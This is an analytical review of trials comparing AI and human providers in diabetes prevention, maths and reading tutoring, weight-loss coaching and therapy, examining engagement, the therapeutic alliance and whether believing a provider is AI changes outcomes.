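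Some people in the Sweetch trial would probably have succeeded without treatment, since a fall in HbA1c of 0.2 points was enough to count as a success. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* describes Alive-PD, an earlier trial of an automated programme, in which HbA1c fell by an average of 0.18 points over six months among people who received only usual care. The untreated success rate in the Sweetch trial would probably have been lower than Alive-PD suggests, because fewer than a third of the coached participants reached any part of the target, but 10 or even 20 per cent is plausible.

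There is some evidence that the human programmes were of normal quality, as Mathioudakis (2026), the lead investigator, reports in the slides *AI for Diabetes Prevention* that their results were similar to those of community programmes elsewhere. This makes the human group a fair sample of the programmes a doctor could refer patients to, but doesn't show that its effect was close to the original programme's. In a meta-analysis of 16 studies in varied settings, cited in the protocol, such programmes reduced new cases of diabetes by 41 per cent compared with usual care, against 58 per cent in the original trial.

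The best estimate is still that the app did about as well as the coaches. A stricter test would have needed many more participants. Ruling out a loss of 5 points would have taken nearly 1,100 people per group at the trial's own settings (80 per cent power and a one-sided alpha of 0.05).

### What the app and the coaches did

Sweetch's algorithm learned from each person's behaviour which prompts to send and when, using data such as their location, calendar, activity and weight. Someone with a crowded calendar, for example, might get a different suggestion from someone with a free afternoon. Sweetch was not a chatbot or an AI therapist, and according to Mathioudakis's slides, it used neither generative AI nor a large language model. The slides mention a version with a language model only under future directions.

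A company that sells a conversational AI coach therefore can't treat this as a trial of its kind of product. Readers could easily make that mistake because the systematic review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* classifies the trial as "Conversational/adaptive AI".

The human programmes also differed from the original. They had planned to meet in person where possible, but most local programmes moved to video during the Covid-19 pandemic, and trial participants joined live group sessions remotely. Abusamaan and colleagues cite a study in which remote and digital programmes produced more weight loss during the pandemic than face-to-face programmes had before it. Because that study compared different periods, it can't rule out that moving away from face-to-face sessions reduced the benefit. The evidence for Sweetch therefore depends on a series of steps, from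 the original coaching to community programmes, then to video groups, and then to the app.

ConscienHealth's *Can AI Replace Human Coaches for Diabetes Prevention?* (2025) summarises further cautions from an editorial that accompanied the trial. The participants were fairly motivated and comfortable with technology, and they came from only two sites. The target also consists of *surrogate outcomes*, which are measures such as weight used in place of the outcome of interest, here whether people develop diabetes.

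### Engagement and preference

More people started and completed the AI programme, but the two completion rates measure different things. To count as completing, people in both groups had to stay for at least nine months. In the first six months, the human group also had to attend at least eight sessions, while the AI group had to use the app at some point in at least eight different weeks, which takes less effort than attending a class.

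The difference in starting is easier to interpret, and may understate the app's advantage in ordinary practice, because the researchers paid for the human programmes and paused enrolment whenever no new course was due to begin within 30 days. Even so, EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients*, which reports on a follow-up paper, gives typical times to start of 11 days for the AI group and 26 for the human group.

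The app may have helped each user slightly less than the coaches did, since more people started it but no more succeeded. If 10 per cent would have succeeded anyway and only people who started could benefit, the app raised the success rate among starters by about 23 percentage points and the coaches by about 26. This difference may not matter to a health service that can't be sure the patients it refers will attend, because more of them will start the app. A patient who is sure to attend might do better with a coach, although the gap is well within the trial's margin of error.

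*User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (2026) examined 151 people in the AI group. Over eleven months, the median user opened the app on 98 days, and use declined over time. People who opened it on more than 175 days had about 2.6 times the odds of reaching the target compared with those who opened it on 49 days or fewer. According to the paper, this association may not be causal, because heavy users may have been more motivated to begin with, and early weight loss may encourage people to keep using the app.

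A survey in the same paper casts doubt on how much the AI contributed. Half of the 128 respondents agreed that the digital scale had helped them reach their goals, and nearly half said the same of weight and activity tracking. Only 29 per cent said so of the personalized prompts, the app's main substitute for a coach. People may misjudge what helped them, but a scale and an activity tracker might have produced much of the benefit without any AI. A factorial design could have separated the effects of these parts, but the trial compared whole programmes.

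According to EMJ, participants also rated the human programmes higher in every area of a 30-item acceptability questionnaire, with the largest gap in overall satisfaction. After a year, 46.5 per cent of the AI group said they would have preferred a human coach, while 31.5 per cent of the human group would have preferred the automated programme. Each group was comparing a programme it knew with one it had to imagine, which may have made the alternative look better. Sweetch's lower score may also be weak evidence about conversational products, because the app didn't try to hold a conversation or act like a coach.

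## How much people use an AI provider

A weekly appointment with a tutor gives a pupil a time, a place and a person who will notice if they don't turn up. Trials of human tutors measure the combined effect of the appointments and the teaching. An AI tutor that teaches equally well could still have a much smaller effect if pupils seldom use it.

Suppose human and AI tutoring both raise scores by 0.30 SD among pupils who take part, and do nothing for the rest. If 90 per cent of pupils offered a human tutor take part, but only 30 per cent of those offered the AI do, the average effect across all pupils offered tutoring is 0.27 SD for the human and 0.09 SD for the AI. The AI's retention ratio is then 33 per cent (0.09/0.27), even though it helps the pupils who take part as much as the human does.

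### Access, time and exchange

"Use" can mean having access to the software, spending time on it, or having a substantive exchange with it, such as asking about an error or explaining a step. Pupils can have access for a year without logging in, or practise for hours without discussing any maths. Substantive exchange matters most when applying evidence from human tutoring to AI tutoring, because conversation is the main thing AI and human tutors have in common.

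In *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026), 61 per cent of the 11,406 university students with access to an AI tutor used it at least once. Half of those users had five sessions or fewer in a semester, while the most active quarter had at least 19. Use can also be concentrated in a short period, which an average doesn't show. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) analysed 12,650 messages from four courses and found that, where the AI was optional, 59 per cent of a semester's interactions fell in a single exam week. The same paper reviewed ten recent studies that had tried such systems with real students. Nine relied on satisfaction surveys and students' own estimates of their learning, and didn't check whether students had used the system as intended.

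### The Khanmigo trial

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) measured access, time and exchange in a large trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. In each of 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo for two school years, from 2024 to 2026. Pupils used it in small, staff-led groups during daily remedial maths sessions they already had to attend. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the schools included practice software without a conversational AI.

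Khan Academy set each pupil exercises at a suitable level. Pupils could open Khanmigo, a text chat, beside the exercise. Khanmigo asked guiding questions and did not give the answers.

Pupils in the Khanmigo grades gained about 0.06 SD a year more than pupils in the control grades on a standardized maths test. The effect was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, but the trial was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. The confidence interval for the second year runs from almost zero to about 0.16 SD.

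These averages include pupils who had left the remedial sessions, often because their scores had improved. In the second year, pupils in the Khanmigo grades were on average in the sessions for only about 61 per cent of the time. Adjusting for this gives an effect of 0.14 SD for a full year of participation, or somewhat less if pupils kept some of the benefit after leaving. That is nearly half of the 0.3 SD in Nickow's review of human tutoring, but it isn't a retention ratio because most trials in that review compared tutoring with ordinary schooling rather than with other remedial lessons.

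At about $15 per pupil per year, even an effect of 0.08 SD may be good value. But message records from 563 pupils in the second year show that pupils talked to the AI very little.

| Measure of use | Result |
|---|---|
| Pupils who ever sent Khanmigo a message | 96% |
| Practice days on which the median pupil sent one | 33% |
| Exercise sessions in which the median pupil sent one | 14% |
| Sessions with a mistake in which the median pupil sent one | 17% |
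| Messages with a mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |

Pupils sent about 94,000 messages during exercises, so the last row works out to roughly 24 substantive messages per pupil over the year. Another 39 per cent of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, such as a number with no explanation. These may be less disappointing than they look, since Khanmigo's questions encourage short answers. About a quarter were clicks on ready-made prompts, and 9 per cent were unrelated to the exercise, such as requests for jokes.

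### Whether Khanmigo contributed to the gains

Pupils might have gained as much from Khan Academy without the AI. Oreopoulos and an earlier team estimated that an hour of practice on the platform raises scores by 0.0047 SD on average, and by 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used it most efficiently. Pupils in the Khanmigo grades practised for 10.8 hours in the second year. They gained 0.08 SD, which is within the 0.05 to 0.09 SD expected from practice alone at those rates.

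This comparison does not rule out a contribution from Khanmigo. If the lower rate is right for these pupils, practice explains only 0.05 of the 0.08 SD. The rates also come from differences between classrooms rather than a randomized trial.

Oreopoulos and Low also found that, within the Khanmigo grades, pupils who chatted more made slightly more progress, but the link disappeared among pupils who had mastered equal numbers of skills. This is weaker evidence against the AI than it seems, because if Khanmigo helps pupils by getting them to master more skills, comparing pupils with equal numbers of skills hides that benefit.

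The design can't separate the AI tutor's effect from the effects of the exercises and the method of choosing them, because all three were introduced together. A third set of grades using Khan Academy without Khanmigo would have isolated the AI's effect. The test may also overstate the programme's benefit, because Khan Academy used pupils' earlier scores on it to choose their exercises. The researchers had registered Tennessee's own state test as a second main outcome, but hadn't reported those results as of August 2026.

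Khanmigo's low use is partly due to its design, so a better design might raise it. During the trial, Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself shortly after an exercise loaded, starting on 29 January 2026, but pupils were no more likely to send messages. In a separate experiment with one class in the same district, Oreopoulos and other colleagues required some pupils to use an AI tutor after making mistakes. The AI's help made pupils more accurate on the next question, but its effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain. A tutor that speaks, or that can see a pupil's working, might still get pupils to converse with it more.

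### Why heavy users mislead

When average use of a product is low, the company that makes it may prefer to quote results for heavy users. Oreopoulos and Low note that the largest effects reported for learning platforms often come from a small group who chose to use them heavily, which Laurence Holt has called the "5 percent problem".

Suppose a school gives 100 pupils software that has no effect on learning. Twenty of them are keen and would gain 10 points over the year without it, while the other 80 would gain 5. The keen pupils use the software most and gain 5 points more than their classmates, which looks like an effect of 0.33 SD on a test with an SD of 15. In a randomized trial, the control group would contain about the same share of keen pupils, so both groups would gain about 6 points on average and the trial would correctly find no effect.

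The estimate of 0.14 SD for full participation in Khanmigo's programme avoids this problem. It starts from the difference between randomly chosen grades, counting every pupil, and then adjusts for how much pupils took part, rather than comparing keen pupils with reluctant ones.

Studies of AI health coaches often compare people who used the coach more with people who used it less. *Personalization of Training and Weight Reduction Using Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2026 review, describes two studies in which people who interacted more with an AI coach lost more weight. The review cautions that motivation may explain this, as it may explain the results of the heaviest users of Sweetch, the diabetes prevention app.

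A school that buys licences for everyone therefore needs the intention-to-treat effect from a trial in which pupils had about as much supervision as the school can offer.

### Adding a person to encourage use

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a person could get young children to use an AI reading tutor more. The researchers ran one trial in after-school programmes, with staff as helpers, and another during the school day, with middle school pupils as helpers. They randomly assigned children to use the AI alone or in a small group with a helper. Helpers encouraged the children and fixed technical problems but didn't teach reading.

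| | After-school trial | In-school trial |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the trial | 174 | 181 |
| Never used the AI, without a helper | 39% | 47% |
| Average weekly use, without a helper | 2.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Weekly use added by a helper | 1.0 minute | 4.4 minutes |
| Increase in stories read with a helper | 71% | 80% |
| Difference in reading scores with a helper | −0.05 SD | −0.13 SD |

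Schools were supposed to provide two half-hour sessions a week, and the supplier said children typically begin to benefit at 30 minutes a week. On average, children without a helper used the AI in only four or five weeks of programmes that lasted 14 to 31 weeks. Those who used it tended to be better readers already, and fewer of them received special education.

Children with a helper read more stories, even though check-ins and reflection took up about half of each session. But helpers did not clearly increase the share of children who ever used the AI, and the extra minute of use a week in the after-school trial could be due to chance. Neither difference in reading scores was statistically significant. That isn't surprising, because the helpers added only about 22 minutes of use in one trial and 98 minutes in the other over the whole programme.

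Both groups had the AI, so the trials don't show whether it can teach reading. Carly Robinson, the lead author, told Chalkbeat, "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

Pupils in Tennessee practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week, far more than these children used the reading tutor. The products and ages differ, but one likely reason for the difference is that Tennessee's staff ran the sessions and pupils had to attend. Use also varied greatly between sites in the reading trials. At one school, children without a helper averaged 18 minutes a week. An adult who makes sure sessions happen may therefore increase time on the platform more than one who encourages children during them, though neither seems to guarantee that children talk much with the AI.

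### Human coaches in a weight-loss app

Coaching companies could cite a larger benefit from adding human coaches. Kapoor, Narayanan and Manchanda, in *Does Access to Human Coaches Lead to More Weight Loss*, used data on about 65,000 customers of HealthifyMe, a weight-loss app founded in India. One paid plan offered only an AI coach, while another offered both AI and human coaches. Over three months, customers with only the AI coach lost 1.22 kg on average, and customers with both kinds of coach lost 2.12 kg. The second group lost 74 per cent more weight, although the difference was only 0.9 kg.

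Customers of a weight-loss app who had a human coach logged food about 102 times a week, compared with 50 for those who had only the AI, according to Michigan Ross' *Human-AI Coaching Models Boost Weight Loss*. They also set themselves higher targets. The coaches may have caused both differences, but people who already intended to work harder may have chosen the plan with a coach.

Sridhar Narayanan raises this possibility himself in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Can Coach You to Lose Weight*. To reduce the problem, Kapoor and colleagues matched customers on age, weight and how they had used the app's free version, among other things. Matching can't adjust for what the app never recorded, such as a doctor's warning or an approaching wedding. They calculated that, in the worst case, the result would stop being statistically significant if a hidden influence like these multiplied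 the odds of choosing a human coach by about 1.3. They consider this reassuring, but a doctor's warning could easily have an influence of that size.

A randomized trial had a similar result. In Northwestern University's *Tech Can't Replace Human Coaches in Obesity Treatment* (2024), Bonnie Spring, who helped lead the trial, says that starting treatment with technology alone produced "unacceptably worse weight loss" than combining it with a human coach. Like the HealthifyMe study, the trial measured the effect of adding a person to software, and neither study compared software with a person working alone.

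### Supportive accountability

People generally use digital programmes more when somebody supports them, according to a review of 208 studies cited in *Enhancing Engagement, Practice Integration, and Skill Learning in Mobile Technology–Delivered Interventions*. *Supportive Accountability* (Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman, 2011) proposes that this is because people keep to a programme when they expect to have to justify to someone what they did or failed to do. In this theory, the supporter must be human, although contact by telephone or email is enough. The supporter must also seem trustworthy, well-meaning and knowledgeable, and a personal bond probably strengthens the effect.

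The theory makes several predictions:

- Coaches will raise use more by asking whether people did the exercises than by asking whether they feel better, because people control only the former directly.
- Checking up on people will work better if they agreed to it at the start and understand the reason for it.
- Highly motivated people will need little or no coaching, and may come to resent it.
- A narrow target, such as logging in three times a week, may produce three logins and little real engagement.

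If the theory is right, an AI that sends reminders will lack part of what a human provider supplies, even if the reminders are well worded. Mohr and colleagues cite evidence that automated reminders help but that human support helps considerably more. However, they wrote long before chatbots could converse fluently, and some users may feel answerable to a chatbot that can.

The theory was presented as a best guess that nobody had yet tested in treatment. Researchers have since used it often but selectively. *Application of the Supportive Accountability Model in Digital Health Interventions* (Kwok, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found 22 studies that based their human support on the theory. All but one tried to make users accountable, though 14 didn't mention any way to build a bond.

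In *Digital Mental Health Treatment and Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*, Chow, You and colleagues (2026) gave a set of self-help apps to women who had had breast cancer. Seventy-two of the women opened the apps on fewer than six days in the first week, so they should have needed coaching most. The researchers randomly assigned about half of these 72 to a coach, who called once or twice and sent weekly texts but didn't provide therapy. Over the next seven weeks, coached women used the apps on an average of 27.5 days and uncoached women on 24.0. At eight weeks, coached women also scored about 4 points lower on a 24-point depression scale. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis, and the difference was no longer significant at six months.

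Other trials are less favourable to the theory. *Comparison of the Effects of Coaching and Receipt of App Recommendations* (Mohr, Schueller and colleagues, 2019) tested coaching with the same family of apps in 301 people with depression or anxiety. Coached participants downloaded more apps but didn't use them more consistently, according to *Human Support in App-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapies for Emotional Disorders*. In *Does Brief Telephone Support Improve Engagement With a Web-Based Weight Management Intervention?*, coaching based on the theory didn't clearly make people feel more accountable. Many participants had dropped out, so the trial may have missed a difference. But people without a coach already felt fairly accountable, perhaps because the website prompted them to record their progress every week and responded to it. Software may therefore provide some accountability without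 a coach.

### When AI increases use

People also miss appointments with human providers. Mohr and colleagues cite figures showing that more than half of patients in ordinary psychological treatment drop out early, compared with 15 to 30 per cent in carefully run trials. So it would be unfair to compare an app's everyday use with attendance in a trial of therapists.

People may use an AI more than a human service that is slow or inconvenient. In the diabetes prevention trial, more people started and completed the app's programme than the human-led one. Speed can also matter within a conversation. *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* compared an AI with a novice human coach. The AI typically replied in about 5 seconds and the human in 38, and participants often said the long waits made them lose interest.

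A convenient AI tutor doesn't change everyone's study habits. In interviews for *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025), 11 university students said that an AI tutor hadn't significantly changed how they did their homework. Some students liked being able to question it while they worked through a problem, and one thought it was probably better than a teacher's office hours.

Higher use can make up for weaker sessions. Suppose a therapist improves symptoms by 0.60 SD among people who attend, but only 40 of every 100 people referred do. The average effect across everyone referred is 0.24 SD. If 80 of every 100 used an AI that improved symptoms by 0.35 SD among its users, the average would be higher, at 0.28 SD. Such a large increase in use is most plausible where people face a long wait or can't attend during working hours. It is much less plausible for pupils who already sit in a supervised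 lesson every day, as they did in Tennessee.

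## The relationship with the provider and the belief that it is human

A client who moves from a therapist to a chatbot gets different replies and also knows that no person wrote them. Either change could affect the outcome. Suppose a therapist reduces depression by 0.60 SD, a chatbot that clients mistake for a therapist reduces it by 0.50 SD, and the same chatbot reduces it by 0.40 SD when clients know what it is. The different replies account for 0.10 SD of the loss, and knowing that the provider is a chatbot accounts for the other 0.10 SD. A better language model might recover only the loss due to the replies.

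The 0.40 figure applies to customers who know they are buying an AI product. Studies that present the software as human, such as the trial of Google's LearnLM tutor, don't capture any effect of knowing it is AI.

### Shared factors and specific techniques

Researchers have long disagreed about why psychotherapy works. *Synchrony in Psychotherapy* describes one side as following a medical model, in which a therapy is like an antibiotic that works no matter who gives it. On this view, CBT works because of techniques such as *exposure*, in which people practise facing what they fear. The other side credits factors that most therapies share, such as the expectation of getting better and, above all, the *working alliance*, which is the bond between client and provider and their agreement on goals and tasks.

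If therapy works mainly through its techniques, an AI that teaches exposure correctly should keep most of the effect, and trials of therapists who taught exposure are relevant evidence. But if the benefit comes mainly from the shared factors, an AI that follows the same manual can succeed only if clients form an alliance with it that helps them as an alliance with a person would. A company that calls its chatbot evidence-based because it uses CBT is therefore assuming that the techniques produce most of the benefit.

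*Anna vs. Judith*, a 2026 trial with 102 socially anxious adults, compared an AI that delivered CBT with one that delivered psychodynamic therapy, which explores hidden feelings and patterns in relationships. After four weeks, symptoms had fallen by 0.72 SD with CBT and 0.79 SD with psychodynamic therapy, and users of both reported a stable alliance. People who think therapies work through factors they share have often cited similar results from different human therapies. However, people on the waiting list improved by 0.54 SD, and neither AI therapy was significantly better than waiting at that point, so the two may have had similar results because both did very little.

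The internet courses described earlier suggest that each side is partly right. Unguided courses reduced depression even though clients had nobody to form an alliance with, and adding a guide increased the benefit.

### What the alliance correlation shows

Clients who report a better alliance tend to have better outcomes. *Alliance and Treatment Outcome in Family-Involved Treatment for Youth Problems* pooled 20 samples and found a correlation of 0.18 (interval 0.10 to 0.27), where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Reviews of individual therapy with adults usually report a correlation a little under 0.3.

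These correlations account for roughly 3 to 8 per cent of the variation in clients' outcomes. Some writers on coaching claim far more. For example, *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches* (2025) cites an estimate that the relationship explains 30 per cent of the variation in success, which would require a correlation of about 0.55.

If the correlation between alliance and outcomes were entirely causal, and an AI lowered every client's alliance by one SD, outcomes would be about 0.18 to 0.28 SD worse. That would be a serious loss, but most of the benefit of psychotherapy would remain, since its effect is usually estimated at 0.7 SD and the loss would be a quarter to two-fifths of that.

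The true loss could be smaller, because other things can produce the correlation:

- Clients who are already improving may rate their therapist more highly.
- People who get on easily with others may report good alliances and also recover faster. Some coaching researchers suspect that alliance scores mostly reflect this trait, because the scores change little over the course of coaching.
- Clients who trust their therapist may do more of the exercises, and the exercises may be what helps.

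*The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a review, provides some evidence for the last explanation. In three of eight analyses, how faithfully patients did their exposure tasks fully explained the link between alliance and improvement. The recent studies with the most frequent measurements of alliance and symptoms found that alliance did not influence symptoms. If alliance works through the exercises, an AI could make up for a weak bond by finding another way to get people to do them.

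Other findings suggest that alliance itself affects outcomes. According to *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden*, a meta-analysis found that outcomes depend more on how therapists differ in their average alliance than on how alliance differs among one therapist's patients. If alliance scores reflected only how sociable each patient was, we would expect the opposite. *Psychological treatments for early psychosis can be beneficial or harmful* used a statistical method meant to account for unmeasured differences between patients, and concluded that therapy could help or harm patients depending on the alliance.

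Studies of a single chatbot can't compare providers in this way, because every user has the same one. Any correlation between alliance and outcome comes from differences in the users and their conversations, and a user's personality is hardest to rule out as an explanation for that kind of correlation.

### Alliance scores for chatbots

Users often give chatbots high alliance scores. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, studied Clare, a chatbot that people can text or talk to by phone. They replaced the word "therapist" with "Clare" in a standard questionnaire. Within days of first using Clare, people gave it an average of 3.76 out of 5, above the 3.45 that the researchers count as high.

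Yet of 348 people who actively used Clare, only 53 were still using it and answering surveys after four weeks, and 21 after eight. Some of the others may have kept using Clare without answering the surveys, or left because they had got what they wanted. Still, few people would say a therapist had a strong alliance with their clients if most of them left within a month.

The questionnaire may measure something different when the provider is software. Some items are about whether the therapist likes and appreciates the client. Users who agree that Clare likes them might believe it, or might only mean that Clare is polite. The items about goals are easier to apply to software, but a chatbot that agrees to whatever goals its users propose could score well on them without helping anyone choose better ones.

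*Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change* (Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan, 2026) warns that alliance with software may differ in structure from alliance with a person, and may predict outcomes differently. It argues that chatbots mostly reflect people's own accounts back to them in a more orderly form, whereas another person can notice what they can't see in themselves. The argument is theoretical, and a language model can suggest an interpretation that its user hadn't considered. The paper also accepts that human therapy often fails to produce deep change, and that whether AI can do so is an open question.

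The questionnaire's scores probably contain some information, because they are related to how much people use a chatbot and whether they improve. In the Kai trial, users who reported a stronger alliance used the chatbot more, and ReachMD reports an indirect link from alliance to improvement in symptoms. *Responsible Relations*, a review of text-based digital therapy, found that alliance predicted later outcomes in six of the seven interventions where researchers had tested this. But someone who likes a chatbot will both use it more and rate it more highly, and a score of 3.76 for Clare isn't necessarily equivalent to 3.76 for a therapist.

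### Labels and ratings of empathy

Researchers can isolate the effect of belief by keeping the words the same and changing only who or what people think wrote them. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies that did this with 6,282 people. Participants described emotional situations and received empathic replies that an AI had written but that were labelled as coming from either a human or an AI.

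Participants rated replies labelled as human as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. The gap appeared with short and long replies, different delays and several language models. It came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants who suspected that a human had used AI to help write a reply also rated it lower. This suggests that people value the thought that somebody cared enough to write, which better wording can't provide.

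These outcomes are ratings and momentary emotions, not changes in a disorder. A patient might find a reply cold and still do the exercise it recommends.

Labels don't always have a detectable effect, even on ratings. *Beyond the Assigned Label* (Ebrahimi, Weisker and colleagues, 2026) gave 187 people a single session with a mental health chatbot and varied whether the label disclosed that it was AI. The label had no significant effect on perceived empathy, satisfaction or the session's impact, but the study didn't check whether participants believed the label. People who were more accepting of AI beforehand rated the chatbot as more empathic. An AI label may therefore do less harm to a product that people choose for themselves than to one that a health service or employer chooses for them.

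A broader review suggests that the disadvantage is common. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) covered 162 studies that compared interactions with artificial agents and humans. People saw the agents as less competent, less likeable and less socially present, and behaved less helpfully and with less moral concern towards them. This behaviour fits the suspicion that people feel freer to let an AI tutor or coach down.

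### Whether belief changes symptoms

Patients' beliefs about a treatment can have a large effect on how well it works. In an earlier trial for social anxiety, researchers gave everyone escitalopram but told some patients that it was an "active placebo", a pill with side effects but no benefit for anxiety. The response rate among these patients was less than a third of the rate among those who knew what they were taking.

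*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) cites that trial as a reason to test beliefs about AI. The researchers gave adults with social anxiety a nine-week online course. Most participants also got written feedback about once a week, either from a human therapist or from a language model whose messages a psychologist checked before sending. The researchers told half of each feedback group the truth about the source and the other half the opposite. The study had 263 participants in total, including one group that took the course without feedback and another on a waiting list.

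Before treatment, 74 per cent of the people screened considered the course more credible when they imagined a human giving the feedback, and 14 per cent when they imagined an AI giving it. But participants who were told that an AI was writing to them finished 0.73 points better on a 68-point anxiety scale than those who were told it was a human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither the real source nor the stated one had a detectable effect on the therapeutic alliance.

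This is the most direct evidence on beliefs and symptoms, and it is somewhat reassuring for makers of AI products. But the confidence interval for the effect of being told "AI" runs from 0.50 SD better to 0.37 SD worse. The researchers had planned for 480 participants, and only about half of those who got feedback supplied final scores.

Many participants also doubted what the researchers had told them. At the end, participants rated the source from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human).

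| Who wrote the feedback | What participants were told | Average belief |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 58 |
| Human | AI | 30 |
| AI | Human | 35 |
| AI | AI | 22 |

Most people who received AI feedback labeled as human evidently suspected that it came from an AI. The label moved beliefs by only 20 points out of 100 on average, so the trial tested the effect of a small change in belief. It did not compare people who trusted that a human was there with people who knew there was none.

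The weekly feedback may also have helped too little for it to matter who participants thought wrote it. People in treatment finished 1.23 SD better than the waiting list, but those without feedback did about as well as those with it, although fewer than half of those without it supplied final scores. Beliefs about the other party could matter much more in a treatment that consists entirely of conversation.

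Feedback that actually came from AI left participants 1.15 points more anxious than human feedback, with an interval from 3.62 points less anxious to 5.91 points more anxious. The upper end exceeds the non-inferiority margin of 3.32 points, so the trial did not establish that AI feedback was an acceptable replacement.

### Humans who pose as AI

Another way to separate the effect of the replies from the effect of beliefs is to tell everyone, including those talking to a person, that they are talking to an AI. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, randomly assigned 90 young adults in China to a chatbot, human counsellors or no treatment. The counsellors were psychology and psychiatry undergraduates with three months of training. Both treatments consisted of two one-hour text-message sessions a week for four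 weeks, and both treatment groups thought their therapist was an AI.

| | AI | Human posing as AI | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety at the start (21-point scale) | 7.97 | 9.17 | 8.77 |
| Fall in anxiety after four weeks | 1.93 | 3.57 | 0.80 |
| Perceived benefit (maximum 75) | 54.0 | 63.7 | Not applicable |

Neither treatment was significantly better than no treatment in the intention-to-treat analysis. The human group did beat the untreated group when Huang and colleagues counted only people who finished the study. The first version of the paper had no intention-to-treat analysis, which a reviewer, Cordos, pointed out in *Review Reports*. Adding one changed the result even though only three people had dropped out. All three seem to have been in the human group, and the new analysis counted them as not having improved.

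The retention ratio is very uncertain. The AI kept 41 per cent of the human effect if we compare the falls in anxiety, but 81 per cent if we compare final scores, because the AI group started out less anxious. Huang and colleagues also picked these participants out of a larger project using criteria they hadn't registered in advance, so neither figure is very reliable.

The gap in perceived benefit is clearer, and the label can't explain it because both groups had the same label. The human counsellors' replies must have been better in some way that participants noticed. In interviews, people in the AI group often complained that replies were formulaic, while people in the human group said replies were slow but more thought-provoking. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, so a current system might well close this gap.

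Posing as an AI probably made the counsellors less effective. They had practised imitating an AI's style, and their clients complained of mechanical language more often than the chatbot's users did. The trial therefore compared a chatbot with counsellors who hid some of what a human provider offers, so an undisguised counsellor's advantage could be larger.

*Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches*, the coaching study mentioned above, used no AI. Graduate students had a one-hour session with either a human coach or a "simulated AI coach". The simulated coach was a professional human coach using software that replaced their face with an animated avatar and made their voice slightly robotic. The coaches didn't know which version the student was seeing. Students reported moderately high alliance with both, and the difference was not significant.

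This result suggests that believing a coach is an AI doesn't prevent an alliance when the coach has a human professional's skills. It doesn't prove that clients bond equally well with AI coaches. Even the narrower conclusion is uncertain, because with 26 students in each group the study could have missed a difference of half a standard deviation. One session also can't show whether people would come back to a coach they thought was a machine.

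### Telling software what people hide from a therapist

Believing that the provider is an AI can also help. Mahat-Shamir and colleagues cite evidence that people often disclose personal information more readily to digital agents, partly because they are less afraid of being judged. Many of Clare's users said they had chosen a chatbot to avoid embarrassment or worries about their appearance in face-to-face therapy.

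In Huang's trial, participants in both groups mentioned feeling less stigma and fewer worries about privacy. Some of them were confiding in an undergraduate, so their sense of safety came from believing they were talking to software. An AI therapist could therefore do better than a human with some clients even if its replies were slightly worse, because even a skilled therapist can do little about drinking that a client is too ashamed to mention.

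None of these studies measured whether extra disclosure led to better outcomes. The benefit probably also varies among clients. In Hlynsson's trial, 49 per cent of participants said they would prefer feedback from a human and 13 per cent from an AI, although the recruitment material mentioned AI, which may have put off people who disliked the idea.

### When human contact is the outcome

For people who seek help because they are lonely, contact with another person may itself be the benefit. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) describes a trial with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student texted daily with a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted daily with a chatbot called Sam, or wrote a brief daily journal entry. The researchers designed Sam to be consistently supportive, following principles from research on relationships.

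UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a peer became less lonely, and that the chatbot, Sam, was no more effective than journaling. Loneliness fell by about nine per cent among the students who texted a peer, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, points out that the paired students had first met briefly in person, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. In his own experiments, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, but the relief didn't build up over a week of daily use. The results may therefore be compatible, since a chatbot could relieve someone's loneliness for an evening without making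 them less lonely in the long run.

The texting trial provides little evidence about therapists, because a fellow student can become a friend, introduce other friends and need support in return, whereas a therapist does none of these things. A therapist who texted the students every day might have done no better than Sam. The trial is more relevant to services whose human version brings people together, such as group therapy, peer support and study groups.

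AI use may also reduce human contact when people aren't using it for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants, 306 of them for two weeks and 319 for one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly to get things done. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and detected participants who broke the rules.

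Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, and the gap was 0.16 SD two weeks after the experiment ended. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead of asking the AI. But the group's mood and general well-being did not improve significantly.

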